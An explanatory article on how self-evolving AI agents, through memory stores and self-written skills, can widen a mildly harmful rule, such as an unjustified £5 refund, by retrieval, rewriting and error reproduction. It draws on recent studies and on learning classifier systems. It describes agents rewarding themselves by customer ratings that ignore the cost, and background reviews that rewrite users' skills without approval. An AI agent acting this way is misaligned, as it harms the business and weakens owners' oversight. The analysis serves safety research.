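# How a mildly harmful rule can spread through an AI agent's memory and skill library

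## What is the worry, and what kind of agent does it concern?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to produce text and to carry out tasks, such as looking up an order, editing a file or issuing a refund. The model's response depends partly on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets in training and that normally stay the same once the product is in use. It also depends on the text the program gives it each time, which contains the instructions, the conversation so far and anything else the program's designer chose to include.

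For some years, agents usually completed a task, returned the result and discarded whatever they had learned. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, calls this the episodic design. Such an agent can be wrong, but if it serves similar customers, it will be wrong about as often in its tenth week as in its first.

Newer agents keep records in a memory store, which holds summaries and lessons from past work, and in a skill library, which holds procedures the agent can run again. The worry is that an agent may save a rule that does a little harm, treat the result as a success, and then apply the rule in more and more situations. A harm that was once too rare to notice would then become common, even though no one had retrained the model and no single incident looked worse than the ones before it.

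### How an agent with fixed weights can still change

The change happens in a loop. The agent works through an episode, which is one task or conversation from start to finish. Then the agent, or a second model acting for it, judges how well the episode went. This judgement is a self-assigned reward, meaning a score or simple verdict that the agent gives its own work. If the judgement is favourable, the agent records what it did. When a later episode looks similar, the program adds that record to the model's context, and the model tends to follow it.

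This process doesn't change the model's weights. Ding and colleagues note that an agent can adapt this way without retraining, by accumulating experience and reusing it. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant, and its own description of its memory is similar. The model remembers only what the agent has saved to disk, and "there is no hidden state". If its owner deleted the files, the agent would return to its original state.

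Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give the loop a formal description. An agent has four parts that can change, namely the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the order in which the steps of a job run). Let θ stand for all four together. On each task the agent produces a trajectory τ, the full sequence of states and actions, and then receives feedback r, which may come from the environment or from the agent's critique of itself. An update function U turns the old parts into new ones:

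θ′ = U(θ, τ, r)

U can change the agent without changing the model, because the model is only one component of θ. Shao and colleagues also study agents that retrain their own weights, but the worry about saved rules requires neither retraining nor an attacker. *SoK*, a review of research on agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes a campaign in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a public marketplace for agents. The mildly harmful rules considered here are instead written by the agent itself in the ordinary course of its work, and nobody intends the harm.

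### The part of a skill that can widen

Jiang and colleagues define a skill as four things together, S = (C, π, T, R).

- C is the applicability condition. It takes what the agent currently observes and the goal it is pursuing, and returns 1 if the skill suits the situation and 0 if it does not.
- π is the procedure. It takes the observations and the history so far and returns the next action, or a call to another skill.
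- T is the termination condition, which settles when the skill has finished, successfully or otherwise.
- R is the interface: the skill's name, the inputs it needs and what it returns, so that the agent or another skill can call it.

Without C, as Jiang and colleagues point out, the agent has a procedure but no built-in way to determine when to use it. T is needed to signal when whatever called the skill can resume. The definition also separates a skill from a plan, which an agent makes for one job and then discards, and from a stored memory of what happened, which does not by itself specify how to act.

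For a rule that spreads, the condition, C, is the most important part to watch. A customer-service agent might have a skill whose condition is "the customer mentions a delay". Its procedure is to apologise and offer a refund, it terminates when the customer accepts or declines, and its interface takes an order number. If the condition changes to "the customer mentions a problem", the skill runs in many more conversations. A reviewer who read only the procedure, termination and interface would miss the change, because those parts stay the same. A rule's scope is the set of situations in which it fires, and a rule is over-general if its scope includes situations where its action is wrong.

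C, the applicability condition, need not be a crisp test. Jiang and colleagues observe that many systems compute a score between 0 and 1 for how well a skill fits the situation, and use the skill when the score passes a threshold. The skill's scope can then grow without any edit to the skill, if the threshold is lowered or the scoring method starts giving higher scores. In other systems C is plain prose. Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research, keeps each skill as a text file. The template in *Skills 系统*, Nous Research's Chinese-language page on the skills system, puts the trigger conditions under the heading "When to Use". But Hermes first receives only a list of names, categories and short descriptions, and opens the full file only when it judges that it needs to. In practice, then, C is a model's reading of a line or two of text, and anyone who rewrites that text may change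 the skill's scope.

Ding and colleagues propose a safeguard called scope non-expansion, under which a change to a stored record may narrow or preserve its scope but must never silently widen it. They use scope in a sense closer to permission, covering the users, tasks, tools, periods and groups a record may be used for. Many more remarks could come to trigger a refund skill while its agent, customers and payment tool stayed the same, and a check on permissions might well pass it.

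### Agents that write their own skills

Two current products fit the description, according to their makers. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* describes Hermes as an agent with a built-in learning loop that creates skills from experience and improves them during use. Hermes can save a skill when, for example, it successfully completes a complex task (five or more tool calls), finds a way around an error, or is corrected by the user. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, a background review also runs about every ten turns. It can create skills and rewrite any skill it learns from, including ones the user wrote by hand. The owner can choose to approve such edits beforehand, but this option is off by default.

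OpenClaw works in much the same way. Its *Skill Workshop* describes skills that "an agent writes for itself". After ten model iterations in a conversation, a background run goes back over the conversation and saves whatever seems worth keeping. By default the change takes effect at once, and OpenClaw stores the previous version so that the owner can undo it. Earlier releases held each new skill as a proposal until someone reviewed it because, as OpenClaw explained in a blog post at the time, a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can become part of how the agent does future work. Owners can still choose to have skills reviewed first.

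In both products, a model's opinion that a procedure worked, or is worth having again, largely decides what enters the library. This is self-assigned reward in the loosest sense. The makers' descriptions show that the loop exists in software people use, but they are not evidence that harmful rules spread. In a small test reported in the newsletter CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, Hermes repaired one script that trains a simple classifier, then saved the method as "data-cleaning-for-machine-learning". That name covers a whole line of work, although the method came from a single script. A name is not an applicability condition, though, and the file itself may have set narrower limits.

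There is also some reason to doubt the quality of what agents save. Jiang and colleagues report figures from SkillsBench, which tests agents with and without skills. Skills curated by people raised the share of tasks passed by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills generated by agents lowered it by 1.3. They attribute the drop to rules that were incorrect or overly specific. The worry here is that rules become too broad, which is the opposite of being overly specific, so the result gives more reason to distrust self-written skills than to fear that they widen.

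Research has paid more attention to saving and retrieving records than to controlling them. Of the 435 works in the survey by Ding and colleagues, 200 deal with writing records and 269 with retrieving them. Only 87 deal with checking a record before it takes effect, and 27 with undoing the decisions that a bad record caused.

### Frequency, harm and a constructed example

Three quantities are enough to describe how much harm a rule does. A firing is one episode in which the agent retrieves the rule and follows it. The triggering frequency, f, is the share of all episodes in which the rule fires. The harm per firing, h, is the average harm done in those episodes. Multiplied together they give the harm per episode, f × h, which is the harm due to the rule averaged over every episode, including the great majority in which it stays idle. If the rule fires in n episodes out of N and does total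 harm D, then

D/N = (n/N) × (D/n)

where the left side is harm per episode, n/N is f and D/n is h.

People often use "harm per episode" loosely to mean h, the harm per firing. A manager who reads ten bad conversations and finds £5 lost in each will naturally report a harm of £5 per episode. But the manager read only conversations in which the rule had fired, so £5 is the harm per firing. From here on, harm per episode always means f × h.

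This example and its numbers are invented. A customer-service agent handles 10,000 conversations a week. It has learned to offer a £5 refund when a customer mentions a delay, whether or not the company owes one. Customers who receive the refund rate the conversation highly, and the agent counts a high rating as a success, but its score leaves out the £5. The refunds are unjustified, so the company loses £5 each time the rule fires. At first the rule fires in 0.1% of conversations, or ten a week.

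| Triggering frequency (f) | Firings per week | Harm per firing (h) | Harm per episode (f × h) | Harm per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | £5 | £0.005 | £50 |
| 1% | 100 | £5 | £0.05 | £500 |
| 5% | 500 | £5 | £0.25 | £2,500 |
| 20% | 2,000 | £5 | £1.00 | £10,000 |

The harm per episode rises 200-fold from the top row to the bottom, from half a penny to a pound, entirely because f increases. An auditor who pulled refund conversations at either point would find the same thing each time: a polite exchange, a satisfied customer and £5 that the company did not owe.

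The example simplifies in two respects. It holds h constant, whereas a rule that spreads into new situations may do more or less harm there. If some of the new customers were owed £5, the average harm per firing would fall as f rose, and the harm per episode would grow by a factor of less than 200. Also, f can rise while scope stays the same. During a postal strike, more customers mention delays, so the refund rule fires more often even though it hasn't changed. A rising f therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that scope has widened. Hermes and OpenClaw both count how often each skill is used, which provides some of the data needed to measure f.

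The case is plausible. Shao and colleagues illustrate their argument with a service agent that comes to associate refunds with good feedback and starts offering them without being asked. They also tested several models on learned shortcuts of this sort. In the table's example, an agent taking a bad shortcut that its memory recommends is only the first step.

The full worry depends on three claims. The first is that a rule saved for a narrow situation gets applied in others where its action is wrong. If rules mostly stay within their original situations or fall out of use, the refund habit costs £50 a week for as long as it lasts, which the company could tolerate. The second is that self-assigned reward drives this widening. A rule might also spread through loose retrieval or careless summarising, and a better score would do little to stop that. The third is that audits that look for harm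 find the problem late, because half a penny per episode is hard to distinguish from normal variation in a refund budget, and the customers who receive the money have no reason to complain.

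## How can a saved rule come to fire in more situations?

A rule's scope can grow in at least three ways while the model stays the same. The program may retrieve the rule for situations that only resemble the original one. The agent may rewrite the rule and drop the condition that kept it narrow. The agent may also write a new rule with the same fault, based on records of episodes in which it followed the old one. Researchers have some evidence for each, but most of it shows agents copying errors, and very little measures how far a rule's scope has grown.

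### Retrieval by similarity

Many agents store a list of past tasks, each paired with what the agent did. When a new task arrives, the agent's program converts its text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program compares this embedding with those of the stored tasks, picks the closest few tasks and gives them to the model as worked examples. Once the agent has finished, the program may add the new task and what the agent did to the stored list.

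In a store like this, the refund rule may exist only as a record of a conversation in which a customer's parcel was late, the agent apologised and refunded £5, and the customer gave a high rating. Suppose another customer then writes that the courier left a parcel with the wrong neighbour. The late-parcel record is the closest match in the store, so the program retrieves it, the agent offers £5, and the program saves this conversation too. The next customer complains about a dented box with nothing broken inside. That complaint has little to do with lateness, but it is fairly similar to the one about the neighbour, so the program retrieves that record and the agent offers another £5.

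For example, suppose conversations lie on a line, with less similar ones farther apart. The original record is at 0, and the program retrieves any record within a distance of 2 from the current conversation. At first, the agent gives refunds only for conversations between −2 and 2. A conversation at 1.8 leads to a refund and a new record there, so the agent now gives refunds up to 3.8. A conversation at 3.5 then adds another record, which extends the range to 5.5. A customer whose conversation is at 5 now gets a refund, even though the program would never have retrieved the original record for that conversation.

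If 10 of the 10,000 weekly conversations mention a delay, 15 a misdelivery and 25 a dented box, the share that triggers the rule has risen from 0.1% to 0.5%, even though the first record is unchanged.

The range of situations in which a record is retrieved also depends on what else is in the store. If the store had held a dented-box conversation that the agent settled without a refund, the program might well have retrieved that one instead. A growing store can therefore narrow a bad record's range as well as widen it. The effect depends largely on which records the agent keeps, and therefore on how it scores its own work, which the next section covers.

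All this assumes that agents copy what they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on three agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. It worked through 2,392 tasks, starting with 100 records in memory and retrieving four per task. AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take over the next few seconds. It worked through 2,000 tasks, starting with 180 records and retrieving one per task. CIC-IoT Agent names the type of attack, if any, behind a sample of network traffic. It worked through 1,200 tasks, starting with 100 records and retrieving three per task. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini.

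For each task, the researchers measured how close the task was to those in the retrieved records (input similarity) and how close the agent's response was to the stored ones (output similarity). For EHRAgent, they calculated input similarity from the embeddings and output similarity with a program that detects plagiarised code. When input similarity was high, output similarity tended to be high too. They call this the experience-following property, and they also found it on the driving task with two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

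They present the relation as curves of running averages, not as a correlation coefficient. The curves don't prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers, so an agent that ignored its memory would show some of the same pattern. The better evidence comes from cases where the stored responses were wrong.

Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for what enters memory. The figures are the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

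| What enters memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every episode | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Episodes that a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Episodes that pass a check against the right answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Two of the agents performed clearly worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, even though they ended with more than ten times as many records. To test whether errors in the records were responsible, the researchers compared AgentDriver with a variant that retrieved the same examples but with the correct path in place of the agent's own. A gap between the two appeared immediately. It widened over time when the agent saved everything or relied on a language model's approval, and it closed when a strict check decided what to save. In a separate run, the researchers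 added random noise to the starting records and allowed no new ones, and performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks.

This is error propagation, in which the agent retrieves a flawed record, repeats the flaw, and may save the result and retrieve it in later tasks. The experiment supports the copying step in the refund example. It doesn't show the refund habit spreading from late parcels to dented boxes, because the researchers tracked overall accuracy and not the range of tasks each error reached. But agents followed their records most closely when the new task closely resembled the old one, which suggests that a rule would spread more easily in short steps than in a single jump from late parcels to forgotten passwords.

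Xiong and colleagues also found that the agent did not follow some records well even when the tasks looked alike, so a close match does not guarantee that it will copy the record.

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) tested copying more directly, using retail tasks much like the refund agent's work. The experimenters picked cases in which ordinary retrieval returned a lesson that people had confirmed to be wrong. They ran 60 attempts with the lesson and 60 without it, keeping the other settings the same. With the lesson, the agent made the error in question in 50% of attempts and succeeded in 40%. Without it, the agent made the error in 30% and succeeded in 55%.

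So the lesson influenced the agent, although the agent made the same error fairly often without it. Removing a bad refund rule might likewise not stop all unjustified refunds, if the model is inclined to offer them anyway. The experimenters chose cases in which retrieval had already gone wrong, so the figures don't measure how often that happens.

*Hippo* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, reports a case that is closer to a change of scope. An agent working on the code-hosting site GitLab had to list the repositories with more than 100 stars that a user had contributed to. There were none. The component that wrote lessons had access to the correct answer, and it saved the advice to return "N/A" if no repository exceeded the threshold. The agent then retrieved this lesson in three related tasks where some repositories did qualify, but it returned "N/A" and failed in all eight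 attempts at each task.

The lesson was worded correctly and included a condition, so a reviewer who read only the lesson could have found nothing wrong with it. But the agent returned "N/A" where the condition did not hold. In a later version of the system, the saved lesson described how to sort the repositories and check their stars, and the agent succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the same three tasks. Between the two versions, the developers had hidden the answer from the lesson writer and filtered out lucky successes, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered.

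In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found something similar with users' personal preferences. They gave agents memories from a user's private life, such as a habit of skimming novels, and then a professional task, such as merging a large product catalogue. They tested whether the agent would choose a "quick" check of the data when the job called for a comprehensive one. Across 105 such scenarios and eight models, 38% to 83% of the critical settings moved to a worse value when the memories were biased, compared with 5% to 12% when they were neutral. The memories stated their private context in full, so the agents had enough information to disregard them.

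The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke this failure, so the rates describe a worst case. The memories were also preferences, not rules the agent had written from its own work. To check whether shared vocabulary explained the result, the researchers gave each task a set of memories written for another task with no key words in common. The effect kept 85% of its size in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. The misapplication can therefore happen without overlapping words, although they make it worse.

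According to *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), memory methods generally give the agent a retrieved experience without checking whether the assumptions behind that experience still hold for the current task.

### Rewriting and merging

Suppose the agent has written down the refund rule: "If a parcel is more than three days late and the customer asks for compensation, offer £5." A background review later merges this with two other lessons about unhappy customers and produces "When a customer is unhappy with a delivery, apologise and offer £5." The new version is shorter and sounds reasonable, but it drops the three-day limit and the requirement that the customer ask. After this one edit, the rule's wording also covers misdeliveries and dented boxes, without any chain of intermediate cases.

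*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that this happens. The researchers ran an agent through 15 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. In one set-up the agent distilled lessons from the current task alone, and in the other it distilled lessons from all the tasks so far into a single store. A language model then labelled each saved lesson. The store built from all the tasks gathered overgeneralised lessons at about five times the rate of the stores built from one task, and the gap widened over the 15 tasks.

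Their explanation is that a model summarising loosely grouped episodes drops the conditions each lesson depended on, so the summary looks relevant to more tasks than it is. They saw this happen in ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents navigate by text commands. Two of its chores are putting an object somewhere and cleaning an object before putting it there, and lessons from one misled the agent on the other.

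There is good evidence about how the lessons were worded, but weaker evidence about how often they fired. A language model judged whether each lesson was worded too generally, and such judges make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues did not count how often each lesson was used, so the fivefold figure shows that broad rules accumulated in the store but does not show that f rose fivefold.

When Zhang and colleagues had the agent summarise several kinds of task together, its memory deteriorated faster than when it summarised one kind at a time. A customer-service agent that keeps one memory store for late parcels, damaged goods and billing disputes looks more like the case with several kinds of task.

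A harmful rule can also start from a good experience. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues selected 33 visual puzzles that the model GPT-5.4 could each solve without memory at least once in ten runs. They then had it repeatedly build lessons from correct solutions to those same puzzles. Its average accuracy on them fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds. Similarly, the refund rule could begin with a payment that the company owed, then become harmful if a rewrite dropped the reason it was owed.

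Memory software can have a similar effect when it first stores something. Dabas and colleagues repeated their tests with three widely used memory frameworks, which automatically select what to keep from a conversation. The frameworks often dropped the personal context of a preference and stored it as a general directive. The agent then read the directive without the clue that the preference belonged in a different context.

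Dropping details is sometimes reasonable, because a rule that applied only to its first case would be useless. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows a memory about a desk lamp in ALFWorld that began as one concrete operation. The agent then confirmed it with several classes of object, and the memory later took a general form that no longer listed them. The agent therefore had broader evidence before the wording became general. In the refund example, the wording becomes general before anyone has checked whether customers with dented boxes are owed £5. The two edits could look identical, so a reviewer would need the underlying episodes to tell them apart.

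Edits can also change a rule in other ways. *SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a weaker "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". When the student fails a training task, the teacher attempts it, and another agent compares the two attempts and drafts an edit to a shared file of skills. The student tries again with the edited file, and the system accepts the edit only if the student succeeds. Every accepted edit has therefore fixed at least one failure, a stricter test than most agents apply to their own notes.

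The skills still drifted. Shi and colleagues examined the edit histories and described three patterns.

- Case-specific drift is a boundary that keeps moving toward the latest case. In a test with questions about scanned documents, a rule for reading off numbers shifted toward keeping units, as in "10 mg". It then shifted toward dropping units that the question had already stated, and shifted again for currency. Each edit was reasonable taken singly. The refund rule's three-day limit might go to one day after one complaint and to five after the next.
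- Skill-bloat drift is an accumulation of rules tied to incidental details. In a spreadsheet test the file grew to 50 rules, some of them about particular cells such as P6:Q6. A version of the system that looked back at earlier cases before editing needed only 6 rules. For the refund agent, this would mean separate rules for particular couriers and postcodes, each of which hardly ever fires.
- Destructive-update drift is the loss of something useful when a later edit overwrites it. One rule set out how to calculate a bonus across several income bands, with limits for each band. A later edit, meant to fix a different failure, pushed the same rule toward a general instruction to write code that runs, and weakened the calculation.

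The third pattern is the closest to the refund worry, because a broad instruction displaced a specific one. For example, a rule might be "refund £5 after three days, £10 after ten, and nothing if the customer chose slow delivery". Rewriting it as "settle delivery complaints quickly and generously" would remove every limit. But rewriting it as "answer delivery complaints with accurate tracking information" would end the harmful habit, because it would remove the refund as well.

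Bloat also limits spread, since a rule about one courier applies to very few situations. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar narrowing when they gave their agent tasks from a single family of puzzles. Its memory still worked for exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Judging by these results, repeated rewriting seems to make rules unstable in general. Whether a rule comes to cover more situations probably depends on how varied the episodes are and on what the agent merges it with.

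Shi and colleagues don't say how common each pattern was, but they report that removing access to the edit history lowered the average score over five tests from 66.8% to 58.7% and increased the number of rules from 38 to 85. Nearly all of the loss came from the spreadsheet and mathematics tests, and each score comes from a single run. The comparison supports the claim that unchecked editing does damage, but it doesn't show how much of the damage came from rules that had become too broad.

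### New rules from old records

Suppose a manager notices the refund rule and deletes it. The memory store still holds transcripts of conversations in which the agent followed the rule, and they look like good work. Some involve misdeliveries and dented boxes, because the rule had already spread to those cases. A week later, the agent reviews its best-rated conversations and, without seeing the deleted rule, writes a broader version of it: "A small goodwill payment resolves most delivery complaints."

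Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They distinguish it from error propagation, in which the agent retrieves a faulty item and acts on it again. In reproduction, the fault reappears in a newly written rule, by this path:

old rule → trajectory → retrieved records → new rule

The old rule affects what the agent does, the resulting trajectory goes into the records, and the agent derives the new rule from those records. A reproduced rule may have the same scope as its parent or a narrower one, so reproduction doesn't by itself raise f. But it preserves the fault and gives the agent another chance to word the rule more broadly.

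To analyse one occasion when the agent writes a rule, Wang and colleagues first label each record with the saved rules that were in the agent's context when it produced that record. These rules are the parents of any rule the agent later draws from the record. They also assume a fixed test that flags some rules as harmful, and then define three probabilities.

- Exposure, q, is the probability that the records used for the new rule have at least one flagged parent.
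- The conditional reproduction coefficient, α, is the probability that the new rule is itself flagged, given that exposure.
- The admission probability, η, is the probability that the agent saves the new rule, given that it is flagged and has a flagged parent.

The bound follows from the definition of conditional probability. Let C be the event of exposure, A the event that the new rule is flagged, and W the event that the agent saves it. The probability of exposure followed by a flagged rule is

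Pr(A and C) = Pr(C) × Pr(A given C) = qα

and the probability that the agent also saves that rule is

Pr(A and C and W) = Pr(A and C) × Pr(W given A and C) = qαη

The agent can also write and save a flagged rule without any exposure, so the total probability of a saved flagged rule is at least this large:

Pr(A and W) ≥ qαη

The argument assumes only that q and α are above zero, because otherwise one of the conditional probabilities would be undefined. The three events do not have to be independent.

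As an invented example, suppose the refund agent writes 100 new rules under the same conditions. Thirty of them draw on at least one transcript from a conversation in which a flagged rule was present (q = 0.3). Of those 30, 12 are themselves flagged (α = 0.4), and the agent saves 6 of the 12 (η = 0.5). So 6 of the 100 new rules are flagged, have a flagged parent, and are saved, which is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06.

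Suppose that 10% of the other 70 rules are also flagged, and that the agent again saves half of the flagged ones. This adds 3.5, for a total of 9.5 in 100, above the bound of 6. If the company kept every exposed transcript out of the process, q would be zero and all 100 rules would come from unexposed records. At the same 10% rate, the agent would still save about 5 flagged rules in 100. In this example, cutting off the old rule's influence would remove only roughly half of the saved flagged rules, because the model produces some faulty rules even without that influence.

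α describes one act of writing, so it doesn't measure how fast bad rules multiply. Wang and colleagues warn that it is "not an offspring count, a causal effect, or a growth factor". If the refund rule's transcripts feed into one new rule, the expected number of saved, flagged offspring is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If they feed into ten, the expected number is 2, although α is the same. Some of those offspring would have been faulty anyway, several flagged parents may share one offspring, and the agent may meanwhile delete old rules. A fault with an α of 0.4 could therefore die out or spread. The quantities can also change as the store changes, so it would be a mistake to project many rounds ahead by multiplying the bound by itself.

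The analysis shows more firmly that deleting only the original rule leaves every saved rule descended from it in the library, along with the trajectories. To delete the descendants too, the manager has to know which they are, and the new lesson about goodwill payments may not mention the old rule. Finding that lesson requires a lineage, a record of which rules were in use when each transcript was made. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the influence is irreversible. Their proposed design discards each new rule after one use, which stops direct reuse, but it keeps the trajectories, so a discarded rule could still influence later rules through them.

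They also looked for signs of reproduction in their experiment logs. They flagged a saved rule if at least three held-out test episodes retrieved it and the success rate in those episodes was at least 5 percentage points lower than in the held-out episodes that did not. In most of the six combinations of model and test they examined, rules with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged than rules without one. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for the model Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld.

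Error reproduction would produce this result, but so could other things. If a kind of task is difficult, every rule that the agent retrieves for it could have a low success rate. Parent and offspring often deal with the same kind of task, so both would be flagged even if neither did any harm. They may even share test episodes, in which case one failure counts against both. The minimum of three episodes adds noise, because a single failure out of three moves a success rate by 33 points, far more than the 5 needed for a flag. A flag shows only that a rule was associated with lower success, so it doesn't establish that parent and offspring contain the same error.

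Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of this and state that the audit identifies no causal effect. They give no counts for the two groups, so the gap of 0.55 could come from only a few rules. They also had not recomputed the totals for the current version of their paper or checked them against the underlying logs. We treat the audit as a reason to look for error reproduction, but as very weak evidence of how common it is.

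The evidence is better for the separate links in the chain. For the link from rule to trajectory, Wang and colleagues gave a model 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, with correct skills, incorrect skills of the same intended scope, or no skills. It succeeded on 40% of tasks with the correct skills, 20% with the incorrect ones and 23% with none. The model completed only about one fewer task with incorrect skills than with none, so a wrong rule may be hard to spot by its effect on success. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the resulting records led to new faulty rules.

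Zhang and colleagues gave an agent the same puzzles in the same order and let it add lessons but never edit them. The agent reached 50% accuracy when it could see its earlier lessons while writing new ones, and 70% when those lessons were hidden. Seeing the earlier lessons evidently made the later ones worse. But this agent read its earlier lessons directly, whereas in the refund example the manager has deleted the rule, so it can be passed on only through the transcripts.

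## When does the agent's own reward make a rule spread, and when does the rule die out?

Loose retrieval and careless rewriting can carry a rule into new situations. The rule stays in use there only if the agent keeps it and chooses it over the alternatives, which usually depends on some score of its past success. Researchers worked on the same problem decades ago with learning classifier systems. These programs hold a population of simple rules, credit those that lead to reward, and breed new rules from the ones with the most credit.

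### Rules that compete on reward

John Holland proposed these systems in 1976 and built the first one with Judith Reitman two years later, as Bull (2014) recounts in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*. Each rule pairs a condition with an action. The condition is a string of the symbols 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit, so 1#1 covers both 101 and 111. A rule with more # signs has a wider scope. The program works in a cycle:

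1. It receives a description of the current situation as a string of digits and collects every rule whose condition matches.
2. It picks one or more of those rules, giving better odds to the ones with more credit, and carries out the action.
3. If a reward arrives, it adjusts the credit of the rules that led to it.
4. From time to time it takes rules with high credit as parents, recombines and mutates them, and puts the offspring in place of rules with low credit.

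In the standard design that Holland published in 1980, each rule's credit is a single number, called strength, which roughly tracks the average reward the rule has led to. The program uses strength to choose both which rule acts and which rules become parents. A rule with an inflated strength therefore acts more often and leaves more descendants.

As an invented example, suppose a program encounters two states equally often. In state 1, the right action is A, which earns a reward of 1,000. In state 2, the right action is B, which earns 100, while A earns nothing.

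| Rule | Reward in state 1 | Reward in state 2 | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do A in both states | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Do B in state 2 | does not apply | 100 | 100 |

In state 2 both rules match, but the wide rule has a strength of 500 and the correct rule has 100, so the program usually does A and earns nothing. This lowers the wide rule's strength a little, but the next visit to state 1 restores it. With these rewards, the wide rule stays stronger than the correct one as long as more than a tenth of its firings happen in state 1.

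The correct rule may also lose strength while it goes unused. Bull describes later systems that tax any rule that matched the situation but proposed a different action from the one the program chose. At a tax of 10%, ten such occasions would reduce the correct rule's strength from 100 to 35, even though it had never proposed a wrong action.

Tim Kovacs, who analysed these failures, calls such a rule a strong overgeneral. It is over-general because its action is wrong in some of the situations it covers, and strong because it has more strength than the correct rule it competes with. Kovacs's 2001 paper, *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, calls these rules the "Achilles' heel" of the traditional systems.

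Holland's design did handicap wide rules. A rule's chance of acting depended on its strength multiplied by its specificity, the fraction of its condition that is not #. But if conditions are ten digits long and the wide rule leaves only one digit open, it scores 0.9 × 500 = 450 in state 2, while the fully specific rule scores 1.0 × 100 = 100. The wide rule would fall behind only if it left more than eight of its ten digits open.

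Whether a strong overgeneral can exist depends on the reward function, which sets how much each action earns in each state. If B also earned 1,000 in state 2, the correct rule would have a strength of 1,000 and the wide rule would still have 500, so the program would usually do B. Kovacs (2004), in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, traces the problem to biases in the reward function. The bias in the example is that the right action earns ten times as much in one state as in the other.

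*Strength or Accuracy* (Kovacs, Lanzi and colleagues, 2000) shows that such biases occur in the values of all but trivial multi-step tasks, even if the final reward is fair. One reason is discounting, which gives less credit to actions further from the reward. At a discount of 0.9 per step, a final reward of 1,000 gives the last action a credit of 1,000 but an action nine steps earlier only about 387, although the agent needed both.

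Customer service has similar biases, because some customers are unhappy however well the agent treats them. Suppose an agent sends an apology and a tracking link. Customers with late parcels rate this 9 out of 10, and customers with billing errors rate it 1. Correcting the bill is the right response to a billing error, but those customers are already annoyed and rate even that 4. If both groups are equally common, the tracking-link rule averages 5 and the bill-correcting rule averages 4. An agent that ranked its saved rules by average rating would prefer the tracking link even for billing errors.

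In this case, the ratings do reflect the failure, but the agent loses that information when it averages them with ratings from the rule's successes elsewhere. A better scoring method could recover it.

### Rewarding accurate predictions

Holland and Reitman's original program had partly guarded against this by cutting the credit of rules whose predicted reward was higher than their actual reward. The 1980 design emphasized average reward instead, which Bull considers, in hindsight, perhaps the most significant change between the two. Stewart Wilson brought accuracy back in 1995 with XCS, a system he introduced in *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy*.

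In XCS each rule predicts the reward it will earn. The program uses these predictions to choose actions, but it breeds from the rules whose predictions are accurate, whether the predicted reward is large or small. Let p be a rule's predicted reward, ε its average error, R the reward just received, and β a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each reward, the program makes five calculations.

1. It updates the error: ε ← ε + β(|R − p| − ε).
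2. It updates the prediction: p ← p + β(R − p).
3. It converts the error into an accuracy, κ. If ε is below a tolerance ε₀, κ is 1. Otherwise κ = α(ε₀/ε)^ν, where α and ν are constants that control how steeply accuracy falls.
4. It divides κ by the total accuracy of all the rules that matched and proposed the same action.
5. It moves the rule's fitness, which governs breeding, toward that relative accuracy.

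In the two-state example, the wide rule predicts about 500 and is wrong by about 500 every time. With ε₀ = 10, α = 0.1 and ν = 5, its accuracy is 0.1 × (10/500)⁵, or about 3 in 10 billion. XCS can also hold the narrow rule "do A in state 2", which correctly predicts a reward of 0 and so has an accuracy of 1. The program forecasts A's reward in state 2 by averaging the predictions of the rules that propose A, weighted by fitness, so the forecast is close to 0. B's forecast is 100, so the program does B unless it is exploring at random. Kovacs confirms more generally that strong overgenerals have high fitness in a strength-based version of XCS, but not in XCS itself.

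XCS is also designed to favour wide rules. Wilson argued that if two rules propose the same action and are equally accurate, the one with the wider condition will displace the other. Both receive the same credit when they fire together, but the wider rule fires in more situations and so has more chances to reproduce. This is meant to produce a compact set of rules that are, in Wilson's words, "maximally general subject to an accuracy criterion".

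Bull reports a later formal analysis by Butz and colleagues that gives the size of this pressure. If the average rule in a randomly created population has specificity s, the average rule in a group that matches a situation and proposes the same action has specificity

s / (2 − s)

For s = 0.5 this is one third. XCS breeds from that group of wider rules but deletes from the whole population, so each round of breeding tends to make the population's rules wider on average. Mutation counters this by adding specific digits, and the fitness score counters it by limiting the spread of rules that have become inaccurate. The fitness score does not restrain rules that stay accurate however wide they become.

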